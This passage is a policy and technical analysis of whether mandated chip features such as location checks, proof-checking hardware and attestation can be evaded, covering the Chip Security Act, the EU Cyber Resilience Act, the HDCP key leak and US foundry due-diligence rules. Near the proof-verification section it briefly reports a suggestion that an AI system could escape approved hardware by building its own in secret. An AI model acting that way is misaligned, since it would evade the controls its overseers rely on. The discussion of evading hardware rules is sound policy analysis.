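A 180 nm server does the same hashing as a graphics card at about a thirtieth of the lifetime cost. But each server holds 120 very large dies, so its builder would need private masks. Once a competitor has a 16 nm mining chip, the 180 nm server costs 54 times as much as that chip for the same work.

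These successes depended on tasks that need almost no memory or communication. A circuit testing DES keys needs only a few bytes of encrypted text and a range of keys to try, and it sends nothing back until it finds a likely match. A mining circuit needs similarly little data and communication. In both cases, if one chip fails, the others keep working, and twice as many chips do twice the work. A chip training a large model, by contrast, needs gigabytes of weights and has to keep exchanging updates with other chips.

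AI chips also face different competition. The DES machine and the first mining chips competed with processors designed to run any program, which use much of their area and power for flexibility. *Extreme Datacenter Specialization* (Khazraee, Vega and colleagues, 2018) counts data centres built for neural-network arithmetic, like Bitcoin mining, as a success for specialised hardware. The H100 already has large blocks of circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, so an AI chip made at 180 nm has little left to gain from specialising and has to make up for a process more than twenty years older.

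## Whether leaving a feature out gets round the rule

Someone who orders a custom chip can leave out a required feature, and an operator's automatic tests will not stop them. The benefit depends on whether the chip needs anyone else's cooperation. A drone will fly with any controller that can run its motors, but in 2009 a home-designed video recorder could not have copied a protected film from a player's digital output, because the player first checked for a secret key that only licensed manufacturers received.

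### Chips that check a proof before they act

In the most ambitious proposal, *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that powerful hardware should run a program only if it comes with a mathematical proof that the program obeys certain rules. They call such programs proof-carrying code.

People would write the rules in a formal language. Whoever supplied a program would then find a proof that the program follows the rules, probably with help from an AI system. The hardware would check each step of the proof and refuse to run the program if any step was wrong. Checking a proof is quick, even if finding it took an enormous search. A complete checker for MetaMath, a system of formal mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python. Users would therefore have to trust the rules and the checker, but they could ignore how the AI system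 found the proof.

The same hardware could enforce simpler conditions. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest chips that work only in certain places and programs that expire. They also describe GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that run most large AI systems) that would need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens. A regulator could issue tokens to an approved project and shut it down by withholding them. The chip would erase its keys if it detected tampering, to protect its secrets.

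Tegmark and Omohundro want the law to bind every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware. They list "rogue GPU creation" among the things to prevent, and would control both GPUs and the factories that make them. That could work for large accelerators, which few factories can make. They do not consider someone ordering a small chip on a shared run. They say nobody could misuse an openly published AI model in ways the hardware forbids, but this assumes the model has to run on regulated hardware.

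No country requires proof-checking hardware. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes banning artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) unless its makers can at least put numerical bounds on its safety. He compares this to the rules for selling medicines.

### Location checks for exported AI chips

The United States is much closer to requiring location checks. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, proposed the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers taking advanced AI chips to China. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that these chips be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*.

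Later drafts were more flexible. The House Rules Committee's July text, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists several ways to comply. A company could arrange regular audits at the customer's site, or a US-headquartered company could certify that it still controlled the chips. A trusted server could check a chip's location through secure software or firmware, and the Commerce Department could approve other methods. An August text from the House Rules Committee (2025) extended the deadline to one year and covered chips moving between owners or sites within a foreign country as well as exports. If the final law keeps the July options, a manufacturer could comply without adding any circuit to its chips.

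The server check relies on the speed of light:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Real networks are slower, so the chip is usually much closer than that. Someone can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer as long as the key that signs the reply stays inside the chip.

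The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, supporters described it as carrying out part of President Trump's AI Action Plan. By July, the managers of the Senate's annual defence bill planned to include it, according to a news item republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). By November it was in the Senate's version, but The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the administration had still not endorsed it.

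In early December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott became the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defence package. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators had made few changes, but they had not yet released the text and Congress still had to pass the package. At that point, the Act was likely to become law.

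In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays his account, which Nvidia did not confirm. Nvidia has since said it will require some cloud providers outside the US to use the company's own location tracking, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. That makes it hard to argue that the checks are infeasible, though it doesn't show that they would stop a determined smuggler.

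The bill has little to do with chips made on open kits. As introduced, it covered the export-control categories for advanced computing chips. The main test for those categories multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. US rules adopted in 2023 set the threshold at 4,800. An H100 scores about 15,800, while the 180 nm die imagined in the previous section scores 0.8. The die's designer could leave out a location check because the bill would not require one.

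### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU has already passed a broader product security law, the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847). It covers hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network, including components sold separately. Manufacturers must protect their products from unauthorised access, sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities and fix security problems that appear later. The Act does not require location checks or proof checkers.

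Annex III of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act lists "important" products that face stricter assessment, including custom chips (application-specific integrated circuits, or ASICs) with "security-related functionalities". Manufacturers can assess these chips themselves if they follow recognised standards, but otherwise they need an outside assessor. Tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers are in a higher class that always requires an outside assessor. A custom chip with no security functions falls outside the annex, so leaving those functions out makes the assessment easier. The Act's general requirements still apply if someone sells the chip.

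The duties begin when a business supplies a product on the EU market, even free of charge. A person who has a chip made for personal use and doesn't supply it to anyone therefore has no duties as its manufacturer. The Act also allows exhibitors to show non-compliant prototypes at trade fairs and demonstrations, if a visible sign says that the product does not comply and is not yet available. A start-up could test and show a chip from a shared run on these terms, but would have to comply before selling it.

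The Act came into force on 10 December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027 and do not cover products on the market before then, unless someone substantially modifies them. Old chips without the newer protections will therefore stay in legal use for years.

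### Four places to enforce a rule

A rule on sales binds sellers, so it does not cover a home-designed chip that nobody sells. How well such a chip works depends on its design. Lawmakers could extend the rule to the foundry that makes the chip or the operator that takes the order, but the foundry or operator would then have to recognise the customer or the circuit.

A partner device or server can require attestation, a cryptographic proof of what a device is or what it runs. The partner sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that an approved manufacturer has certified. Even with a perfect signing circuit, a home-designed chip has no certified key, so the partner rejects it. The rejection matters only if the user needs the partner. Attestation proves only that an approved chip signed the number, so a different chip may be doing the actual work.

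A regulator can also control a scarce resource that the chip or its machine needs, as long as an evader cannot do without it. Tegmark and Omohundro's tokens would not qualify, because a GPU needs tokens only if someone designed it that way, and a home-designed chip would run without them. Special chemicals or production slots at an advanced factory would qualify, since no change to the circuit removes the need for them.

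Inspectors can check machines in use for the feature. A chip without the feature works until an inspector finds it, so how well the rule works depends on how often inspectors find such chips and how heavy the penalty is. A remote location check cannot replace these visits, because the server has records only of registered chips and will not detect that an unregistered one has failed to reply.

The table applies these four methods to three machines, assuming that the owner has fitted a home-designed chip without the required feature.

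| Where the rule applies | Drone controller | DNA synthesiser | Data-centre accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | Works | Works if the chip can run the machine | Works, but is far too slow if made on an open kit |
| Attestation to a partner | Works unless the drone needs the partner to fly | Works unless the partner supplies something essential | Cannot join systems that demand it |
| Scarce resource | Works, since drone parts are common | Stops if suppliers withhold reagents | Depends on access to advanced factories and memory |
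| Inspection in use | Works until someone finds the drone or pilot | Works until an inspector visits | Hard to hide at large scale |

### A drone controller

Suppose a law requires every drone controller to refuse to fly near airports. A controller only has to read motion sensors and adjust a few motors, which an open-kit chip can easily do. The motors work the same with or without the airport check, so a chip that left it out could still fly the drone. So could an ordinary microcontroller running free flight software such as ArduPilot.

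A mobile network could refuse to connect a drone that fails attestation, but the pilot could use a separate radio link or program the route in advance. Controlling parts would not help much either, because the motors and batteries have too many other uses.

Inspecting devices in use is more promising, and US aviation rules already rely on it. Most drones in the US must broadcast their identity and position by radio. The rule exempts home-built drones from the manufacturing standard, but their pilots must still attach a broadcasting module or fly in an approved area. If a police officer can see a drone but receives no broadcast, the missing signal is a reason to look for the pilot. This works reasonably well against careless hobbyists, but it would not stop someone who plans a single attack and does not expect to keep the drone.

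### A DNA synthesiser

A DNA synthesiser makes DNA with a chosen sequence from chemical ingredients. Commenting on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* on the forum LessWrong, Omohundro notes that many suppliers sell these machines for a few thousand dollars with no control over what they make. He proposes that a machine should accept only sequences that a governing body has approved with a digital signature. It would erase its keys if someone tampered with it.

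An online check of this kind stops a user who keeps the manufacturer's electronics. It is weaker against someone able to replace them, because a new controller could be built without the check. Erasing the keys protects the secrets in the old controller but does not by itself prevent another one from running the machine. Omohundro says the protection has to be built into the device's core operation, which would make replacement much harder than swapping one chip.

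Reagents are a better point of control. If suppliers send them only to customers and machines they have recently verified, the owner of an altered machine cannot get them, whichever chip is inside. An electronic tag on the reagent bottle would be less effective because it relies on the machine to read the tag and reject the bottle. Controlling supply works best if there are few suppliers and no easy substitutes.

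Many laboratories order finished DNA from a company and do not own a synthesiser. The company can check the sequence on its own premises, so the customer cannot avoid the check by replacing a chip.

### A data-centre accelerator

Leaving a location check out of an open-kit accelerator achieves almost nothing, because matching one H100 would take about 20,000 such chips for the arithmetic alone and more than 100,000 once memory limits are included. Even on the lower count, the equivalent of 1,000 H100s would draw about 40 megawatts, which would be hard to hide from an electricity company.

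A government or large company could instead have a modern accelerator designed without the feature. Huawei already sells its own AI chips in China, and US rules on what Nvidia must build into its products do not change Huawei's chips. The scarce resource is the equipment for making advanced chips. The Match Act, in the same defence package as the Chip Security Act, would press US allies to restrict the sale and maintenance of that equipment. The Standard reports that supporters expect this to slow China's development of its own AI chips.

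Most groups that want to avoid a location check have easier options than designing a chip. They can look for accelerators that left the factory before the rule took effect, or rent computing power abroad. Some Chinese firms already rent time on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to The Standard. Those chips would pass a location check because they are in a permitted country, so lawmakers have proposed a separate bill on remote access.

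Attestation would be more useful within large data centres. If approved accelerators were built not to exchange data with uncertified ones, an evader could not mix the two in one cluster. A cluster made entirely of uncertified chips would still work, so attestation helps only while approved chips are much better than the alternatives.

### What happened to HDCP

The film and electronics industries have used attestation in video equipment for more than two decades. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel developed, encrypts video on its way from a player to a television. An Intel subsidiary gives secret keys to manufacturers that accept a licence forbidding them to make devices that copy protected video freely. Before sending a protected film, the player checks that the receiving device has valid keys.

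In the original version, all the keys came from one secret table of numbers, the master key. In a tiny example, the table's first row is 3 and 5, and its second row is 5 and 2. The player has the public identity 10, so its keys are the first row. The television has the identity 01, so its keys are the second row. When someone connects them, they exchange identities, and each takes its own key at the position where the other's identity has a 1. The player takes its second key and the television takes its first. Both now have 5, though neither has sent it over the cable.

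The real table had 40 rows and 40 columns of 56-bit numbers, and each identity had twenty 1s. Writing M for the table and a and b for the two identities, the general rule is

b · (M × a) = a · (M × b)

The player calculates the left side and the television calculates the right. The results agree because the table is symmetric, meaning its rows match its columns. In 2001 the researcher Scott Crosby and his colleagues warned that, because the arithmetic was so simple, the keys from about 40 suitable devices would give an attacker enough equations to work out the whole table.

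In September 2010 someone anonymously published the master key online, with instructions for generating device keys from it. Intel confirmed that the key was genuine. Its spokesman, Tom Waldrop, told Fox News that anyone who wanted to use it "would have to implement it in silicon", meaning make a chip. Intel also threatened legal action against anyone who built a device to get round the protection.

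The argument was reasonable for custom chips. SkyWater's open kit was still ten years away, and a private mask set cost far more than most hobbyists could afford. But within weeks, Rob Johnson and Mikhail Rubnich of Stony Brook University released free software for HDCP encryption and decryption. They estimated that two cores of a fast desktop processor could decrypt full high-definition video as it played. An ordinary computer of the time still needed extra hardware to receive the signal from the cable.

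That hardware soon appeared, also without a custom chip. In 2011 Andrew Huang, the designer of the Baochip processor, introduced NeTV, a device that used an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip, to put messages on top of protected video. NeTV encrypted the messages to match the video and did not decrypt the video itself. Later that year, Tim Güneysu's group at Ruhr University Bochum intercepted protected video with an FPGA board that cost about €200.

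The licensing company could no longer fix the problem by adding individual devices to HDCP's list of revoked identities, because anyone with the master key can generate a new identity. A newer version of HDCP already existed, and the leaked key does not work on it because it uses different cryptography. Manufacturers could therefore protect newer films and equipment, but they could not easily replace all the older televisions that people already owned.

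The leak probably had little effect on film piracy, because pirates already had simpler ways to copy discs. The law still limited what companies could openly sell. Huang wanted to offer a later device that could decrypt video, and in 2016 he sued the US government over its ban on such tools. In 2022 an appeals court declined to block enforcement of the ban against him.

Until the master key leaked, someone with a home-designed chip had no practical way to join the system without obtaining valid keys. After the leak, a desktop computer or a reconfigurable chip could do the necessary calculations. Giving each device an independent key would limit the damage from one leak, although the authority that certifies those keys would still hold a secret that attackers would want to steal.

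### When an ordinary microcontroller is enough

For most control tasks, an evader has no reason to order a custom chip. Raspberry Pi's RP2040, a microcontroller that went on sale in 2021 for $1, runs at 133 MHz and has 264 kilobytes of memory. Its clock is about twice as fast as Basilisk's, and a shop can deliver it within days, while a custom chip takes months.

The microcontroller is also easier to correct, because the owner can fix a mistake in the program and try again that afternoon. If a task needs faster or more precisely timed logic, an FPGA is often enough, as it was for HDCP. A rule that fails against these products would fail even if nobody had published an open design kit.

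Custom silicon becomes more useful to an evader if regulators require the feature in all new microcontrollers and FPGAs. Even then, the evader could instead use some of the billions of older parts already in circulation. A custom chip also makes sense for narrow tasks such as code-breaking, but its speed does not depend on leaving out a required feature.

### Can the proofs do what their supporters want?

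Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that proof-checking hardware could not provide the guarantees that Tegmark and Omohundro describe, because a proof applies to a mathematical model and the physical world may differ from that model. His example is the landing of NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers proved that the rover's software was free of certain internal errors, but the proofs did not cover a broken transistor or the descent itself. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for only a fifth of the risk.

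Safety is even harder to prove for DNA. Dickson says that to prove a new virus could not harm anyone, a computer would have to simulate its effects on a whole human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write software with proofs, but does not think this can replace other work on AI safety.

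Omohundro replies that a synthesiser only has to check for a signature from people who have already judged whether a sequence is harmful. This is far easier to prove, and another participant in the discussion complains that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than the one his opponents made. But Tegmark and Omohundro's paper describes machines that require proof that a design is safe for humans, so Dickson had good reason to read it that way. The signature check is more practical, though it can only be as good as the judgement of whoever signs.

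Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them matches the one described in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden extra circuit. He concludes that any guarantee would need intensive, continuous inspection of the hardware, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. Omohundro would use tamper sensors and secure records of where each component came from and who maintained it. Such records could expose an uncertified chip in an approved machine, but only if somebody checked them.

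Omohundro accepts that physical effects can undermine a correct digital design. He gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads certain memory cells so often that nearby bits change. He wants designers to prove that a chip resists such effects. An engineer in the same discussion replies that chip companies can formally verify only small parts of their designs today. One team's proof for a circuit that divides numbers took a computer seven and a half hours. That is not long for something a company does once, but a whole accelerator is far more complicated.

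Another participant suggests that an AI system, or the people controlling it, could avoid approved hardware by building its own in a hidden place. Omohundro calls hidden AI systems a potentially huge problem. His long-term plan requires every AI system to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the years before this is in place to be the most dangerous. He suggests that sensors could watch for secret facilities while keeping other information private, but says he does not yet understand how this would work.

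He also points out that Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that Meta has published, can run on a $90 Raspberry Pi 5 computer. New rules for accelerators would not affect the copies of that model or the computers that people already own. The rules could still restrict training much larger models, as long as training them required chips that only a few factories could make.

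## Checking the customer and the end use

The automatic tests on a layout do not show who ordered a chip or why, so an operator has to ask. Small operators mostly ask for promises and large foundries use longer questionnaires, but a customer who lies can get past both. In the best-documented case, dies that the world's largest foundry had made for one customer were found in the processors of a company under US export restrictions. The US government has since stopped relying on the customer's word for the most advanced chips, but the new rules do not cover the manufacturing processes that have open-source design kits.

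### What small operators ask for

Everyone who submits a design to Tiny Tapeout accepts its *Terms and Conditions*. In the version dated 27 October 2024, designers promise that their design is legal, that they have the right to use it and that they do not intend it for an illegal or fraudulent purpose. The company is "not obligated to verify, review, test or otherwise evaluate" what they send. It can still reject any design or customer at its discretion, and if it does, it gives a voucher for the fees already paid.

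The contract has a long export clause in which designers promise that US arms-export rules do not cover their design. Under the ordinary export rules, the design must either be in EAR99, the catch-all class for goods not on the US control list, or be controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. Designers also promise that they do not live in a sanctioned country, are not on a US blacklist and are not controlled by anyone who is. They must give Tiny Tapeout any export information it requests, and tell it within three business days if they come under sanctions. If they sell their chips, they must bind their customers to the same laws.

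Designers already promise in this contract to comply with all applicable laws, so a rule requiring a feature in chips would need no new contract wording. A designer who left the feature out would breach the contract as well as the law, and would have to cover Tiny Tapeout's costs if a third party sued. The company would learn of the breach only if somebody examined the circuit, which outsiders can do because Tiny Tapeout publishes every design it accepts.

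Efabless' *Terms of Service* (2017), written three years before the first SkyWater kit went online, required less. Users had to be at least 18 and not barred by export law from using the service. They guaranteed that their information was accurate, that they were free to enter the agreement and that their designs did not infringe anyone's rights. The guarantees did not cover what a chip was for, although customers who later had chips made may have signed further agreements.

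wafer.space lists seven steps from buying a slot to receiving the dies. They include checks that the factory can make the layout, but no question about its purpose, though customers may meet one on the submission site or in a contract. Most first-run customers published their designs, so if the 29 available ones are all of those, fewer than 29 customers kept theirs private. That is a small enough number for someone to review each private design by hand, but only wafer.space and GlobalFoundries are in a position to do it.

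Europractice requires more paperwork. Customers register online and return a form signed by someone authorised to act for their organisation. They must also complete any questionnaire Europractice needs to decide whether a chip is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. If EU law requires an export licence, Europractice does not have to deliver until the authorities grant it. Customers may not use its runs for weapons of mass destruction, cyber-surveillance or military purposes in a country under an arms embargo, and the terms give China as an example of such a country.

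According to Europractice, customers for IHP runs have to send their export information by the registration deadline and the finished layout up to 14 days later. Reviewers therefore have to judge a chip before seeing its circuit. Asking early saves everyone work if the chip is refused, but the customer's information is of little use unless someone compares it with the layout when it arrives.

The US government-backed 28 nm run at TSMC is much stricter. *CXR Service Center & 28nm MPW Shuttle* (Wong and Omid-Zohoor, 2026) describes a confidentiality agreement between the customer, the hub that organises the run, a wafer broker and TSMC. TSMC therefore has a direct agreement with each customer, whereas GlobalFoundries has none with wafer.space's customers. The hub pays more than $1.1 million for the masks and accepts few projects, so vetting each one adds little to the cost.

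Tiny Tapeout has much less money to spend on each customer. If a basic check took fifteen minutes of staff time at €40 an hour, it would cost €10, a fifth of the price of a €50 tile. The same check would cost well under 1% of the price of an $8,000 wafer.space slot, where even several hours of checking would be affordable. A slot also delivers 1,000 chips, so if a regulator wanted small operators to vet their customers, it would make sense to start with slots and exempt tiles.

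### A fuller questionnaire

Georgia Tech, a public university in Atlanta, reviews chip designs before its researchers send them out to be made. Researchers need a review if the chip will be made outside the US, if the design will leave the university, or if the foundry asks for one. Georgia Tech's *Export Questionnaire for Chip Fabrication*, updated in September 2024, includes detailed questions about chips from GlobalFoundries, the foundry that manufactures wafer.space's runs. Each design needs its own form.

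The table lists the main questions and how someone other than the customer might check the answers.

| Question | What a checker could use |
|---|---|
| What is the product, and what is its final use? | The circuit may suit the stated use, but it usually suits others too |
| Will it help anyone make or handle nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles to carry them? | Almost nothing except the customer's word |
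| Did anyone design or adapt it for military use? | The sponsor and source of funding may give a clue |
| Do US encryption controls apply? | The circuit, if the checker can read it |
| What are the export classes of the design and the chip? | The chip's performance, by calculation or measurement |
| If it is a high-frequency radio amplifier, what are its power and frequency? | Laboratory tests of the finished chip |
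| Who will receive it, and in which country? | Shipping records, which show only the first delivery |
| Does the customer know of a link to Huawei, Russia, Belarus or a Chinese supercomputer? | Company ownership records and government blacklists |

The answers about purpose rest mainly on the customer's word. A motor controller would have the same layout whether it was meant for a washing machine or a weapon. The technical answers are easier to check, at least in principle, because they describe physical properties such as an amplifier's power and frequency. Customers provide a graph of these two properties with the form because the export limits vary by frequency band.

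The form asks what the customer has "knowledge" of, which in US export law includes awareness of a high probability. Customers who strongly suspect that their chips will go to Huawei therefore cannot truthfully answer no, even if nobody has told them so. Giving false information can itself be an offence, even if it goes to a foundry and not directly to the government. The questionnaire mainly deters people with a business or career to lose, and it gives investigators a signed statement to use later.

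At Georgia Tech, the export office decides the chip's export class, so someone with less stake in the project checks the researcher's answers. A hobbyist or new company has no such office. If a regulator added a question about a required feature to the form, a university would probably catch an honest mistake, but no one would check a private customer's answer unless the foundry examined the design.

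Shared runs make the form harder to use. A question about a product's final use has a clear answer when one researcher orders one chip, but a Tiny Tapeout chip can contain hundreds of designs with different purposes. If GlobalFoundries asks wafer.space these questions, wafer.space has to answer for all its customers. For the slot that Tiny Tapeout fills, it has to rely on what Tiny Tapeout's customers have promised. Each intermediary makes it easier for a false answer to reach the foundry unchecked.

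### How TSMC's dies ended up in Huawei's processors

The Chinese technology company Huawei has been under strict US export restrictions since 2020. Suppliers need a US licence to sell to it, and the government would probably refuse one for anything that helped Huawei's AI work. The restrictions cover the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC because its factories use American technology.

In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which ordered them as if they were for its own products. According to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026), Sophgo was a front for Huawei, which obtained millions of dies this way. The letter cites an estimate by the research company SemiAnalysis that the wafers were worth roughly $500 million. That is about 3,000 times what wafer.space had taken in orders for its second run while sales were open.

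In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a TSMC die inside. Reuters' *U.S. Ordered TSMC to Halt Shipments to China* (2024) reports that TSMC informed the US Commerce Department and stopped shipments to Sophgo because Sophgo's chip matched the one in the processor. Reuters could not determine at the time how the die had reached Huawei. The committee's letter is much more definite about Sophgo's role, but it comes from a politician arguing for tighter rules and includes no evidence of the arrangement between the two companies.

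TSMC had the finished layout of Sophgo's die before it made any wafers, but it still manufactured the order. When someone later found a suspicious chip, TSMC could match it to a customer because it knew what it had made for whom. Anyone screening small orders could cheaply do the same by storing each layout with the customer's name. These records would not stop a bad order, but they would make it possible to trace a chip that turned up in the wrong place.

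Within weeks, the US government ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain AI chips made at 7 nm or finer to Chinese customers from 11 November 2024. It issued the order by letter, which allowed it to skip the usual rule-making process. Reuters noted that the order affected many more companies than Sophgo and gave officials time to find out whether others were also diverting chips to Huawei. In January 2025, in a measure aimed at foundry customers, the government added 16 organisations, 14 in China and two in Singapore, to the list of companies that need a licence.

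By August 2026, TSMC faced a possible penalty of $1 billion and had cut ties with other firms over similar concerns, according to the House Select Committee on China. That penalty would be twice the estimated value of Sophgo's wafers, so a foundry has good reason to turn down a large order from a customer it does not understand.

### The foundry due diligence rule

The US response to the Sophgo case took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from the end of that month. Since 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had told foundries to be suspicious of a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI processors use. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why this approach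 had failed. A chip with fewer transistors could still be powerful enough to need a licence, and a customer could have a modest-looking die packaged elsewhere as part of a more powerful product.

Looking at the design would not necessarily help. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that contracts may forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that a chip's performance can be hard to judge from the file. The bureau preferred facts that were easier to verify. A foundry always knows which process it is using, and it can work with the company that packages the chip to determine the number of transistors.

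The rule therefore reverses the burden of proof. A foundry that makes a logic chip at the 16/14 nm node or below must presume that the chip belongs to the most tightly controlled class of AI chips and that exporting it requires a licence. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* adds that the foundry must presume that the chip is for data centres. The same presumption applies to packaging companies.

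As first written, the rule gave foundries three ways to overcome the presumption. One was to show that a trusted company had designed the chip. The government published a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple, Intel and Tesla. Others could count as "authorised" for a limited period if they were headquartered in Taiwan or one of the countries that cooperate closely with the US on export controls, and had no parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An authorised designer had to give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry passed on to the government every three months.

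The other two ways depended on packaging. The foundry could package the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed places, and attest that it was below the transistor limit, or one of 24 approved packaging companies could attest to the transistor count. The law firm WSGR gives the basic limit as 30 billion transistors. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts it at around 30 to 40 billion, depending on the year of export and whether the package contains high-bandwidth memory. The count covers the whole package, so a designer cannot get under the limit by splitting a large chip into smaller dies and packaging them together.

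Foundries also have to complete a vetting form for each authorised designer. They must state whether the company is genuine and whether it or anyone else in the deal appears on a government blacklist. They must also note warning signs, such as a freight company as the final destination or a customer who seems to be paying too much. If an answer raises a concern that the foundry cannot resolve, it has to investigate further before going ahead.

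Small operators could use most of these questions unchanged. For example, checking names against the US government's combined list of restricted parties takes minutes, but it would not have been enough in the Sophgo case, because the company placing the order was not the one under restrictions. To catch an arrangement like that, a foundry has to ask who owns the customer, who will package the dies and whether the customer's business could plausibly use so many of them.

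The rule controls who may order an advanced chip, whereas the original version of the Chip Security Act required the chip itself to contain a feature. The rule is easier to enforce than such a requirement because a foundry can apply it without understanding the circuit.

### What changed in 2026

For over a year, it was unclear how much of the foundry rule still applied. It relied on a worldwide licence requirement introduced in the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of limits on AI chip exports issued in the last days of the Biden administration. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The House Select Committee on China warned in August 2026 that foundries might conclude they could sell advanced dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks. It also said that, as far as it knew, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the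 foundry rule.

On 31 May 2026 the government clarified part of the rules by confirming that the licence requirement it had introduced in 2023 applied to companies with headquarters in China and other embargoed countries, wherever they operated, according to Wise's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026). In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) had given designers until 31 December 2026, instead of 13 April, to seek approval. The bureau estimated that this would lead to 20 more approved designers.

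A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the foundry controls and made them stricter. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule removes two of the ways that designers from China and many other countries, including Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, could overcome the presumption. These designers now generally need to be approved or authorised. The government looks at where a designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered, so opening an office in a friendlier country does not help.

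Foundries in every country also need a licence to supply chips in the most tightly controlled class if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this affects some US partners. Israeli companies cannot become authorised, so those that design such chips face immediate disruption unless they are already approved.

TSMC responded by halting affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer has a US licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, which cites two people familiar with the matter. Chinese designers can generally still use 28 and 40 nm processes if their chips do not need high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Under TSMC's guidance, staff should check a customer's parent company, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes, and do the same for orders from overseas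 subsidiaries and intermediaries.

Before November, TSMC could examine certain Chinese designs and decide for itself whether they were powerful enough to need a licence. It can no longer do this for the affected customers. The government has in effect decided that the need for a licence should depend on who these customers are, and that a foundry's technical judgement of their designs is not reliable enough.

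This approach also catches harmless orders. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) relays a report that TSMC put some orders from non-Chinese designers on hold while it checked them, including orders for phone and car chips. TSMC has not confirmed this, and the report passed through two other outlets first. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so the government may still change it.

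### Why a 130 nm chip falls outside the rule

The rule's presumption covers logic chips at 16/14 nm and below, so it does not apply when a foundry makes a chip at 130 or 180 nm. Such a chip would also be far below the transistor limit.

A two-input AND gate normally has six transistors, and on SKY130 it takes up 9.5 square micrometres. That works out at about 630,000 transistors per square millimetre. If a full wafer.space die had the same density across its whole area, it would hold

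20.12 mm² × 630,000 transistors per mm² ≈ 12.7 million transistors

The limit of 30 billion transistors is about 2,400 times what one of these dies would hold at SKY130's density. The real gap is larger because GF180MCU is less dense. A customer would have to put thousands of these dies into one package to reach the limit. Even the largest printable die, about 815 mm², would hold only around half a billion transistors on SKY130, a sixtieth of the limit. A single SKY130 chip with 30 billion transistors would need about 47,600 mm², or one and a half 200 mm wafers.

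The 180 nm accelerator die imagined earlier is also far below the US performance threshold.

Andrew Huang's 22 nm processor and the shared runs at 28 nm are also outside the presumption. Europractice's 12, 16 and 7 nm runs use nodes that the rule covers, but the chips on them are usually very small. If transistor density scaled with the inverse square of the node name, a 12 nm process would fit 117 times as many transistors into the same area as SKY130 does. The smallest standard order, 4 mm², would then hold about 300 million transistors, a hundredth of the limit. A European university could therefore clear such a chip easily if the foundry or an approved packaging company vouched for the count. A designer in one of the countries named in the November rule might not have that option.

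Lawmakers could not copy this rule unchanged to enforce a required feature in drones or DNA synthesisers, because the controllers in those machines are small chips made on old processes. To cover them, lawmakers would have to drop the rule's limits on node and transistor count, and foundries would then have to vet every customer, including students and hobbyists. The existing rule is workable because only a few foundries can make the chips it covers, and relatively few companies design them.

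### Published kits and designs

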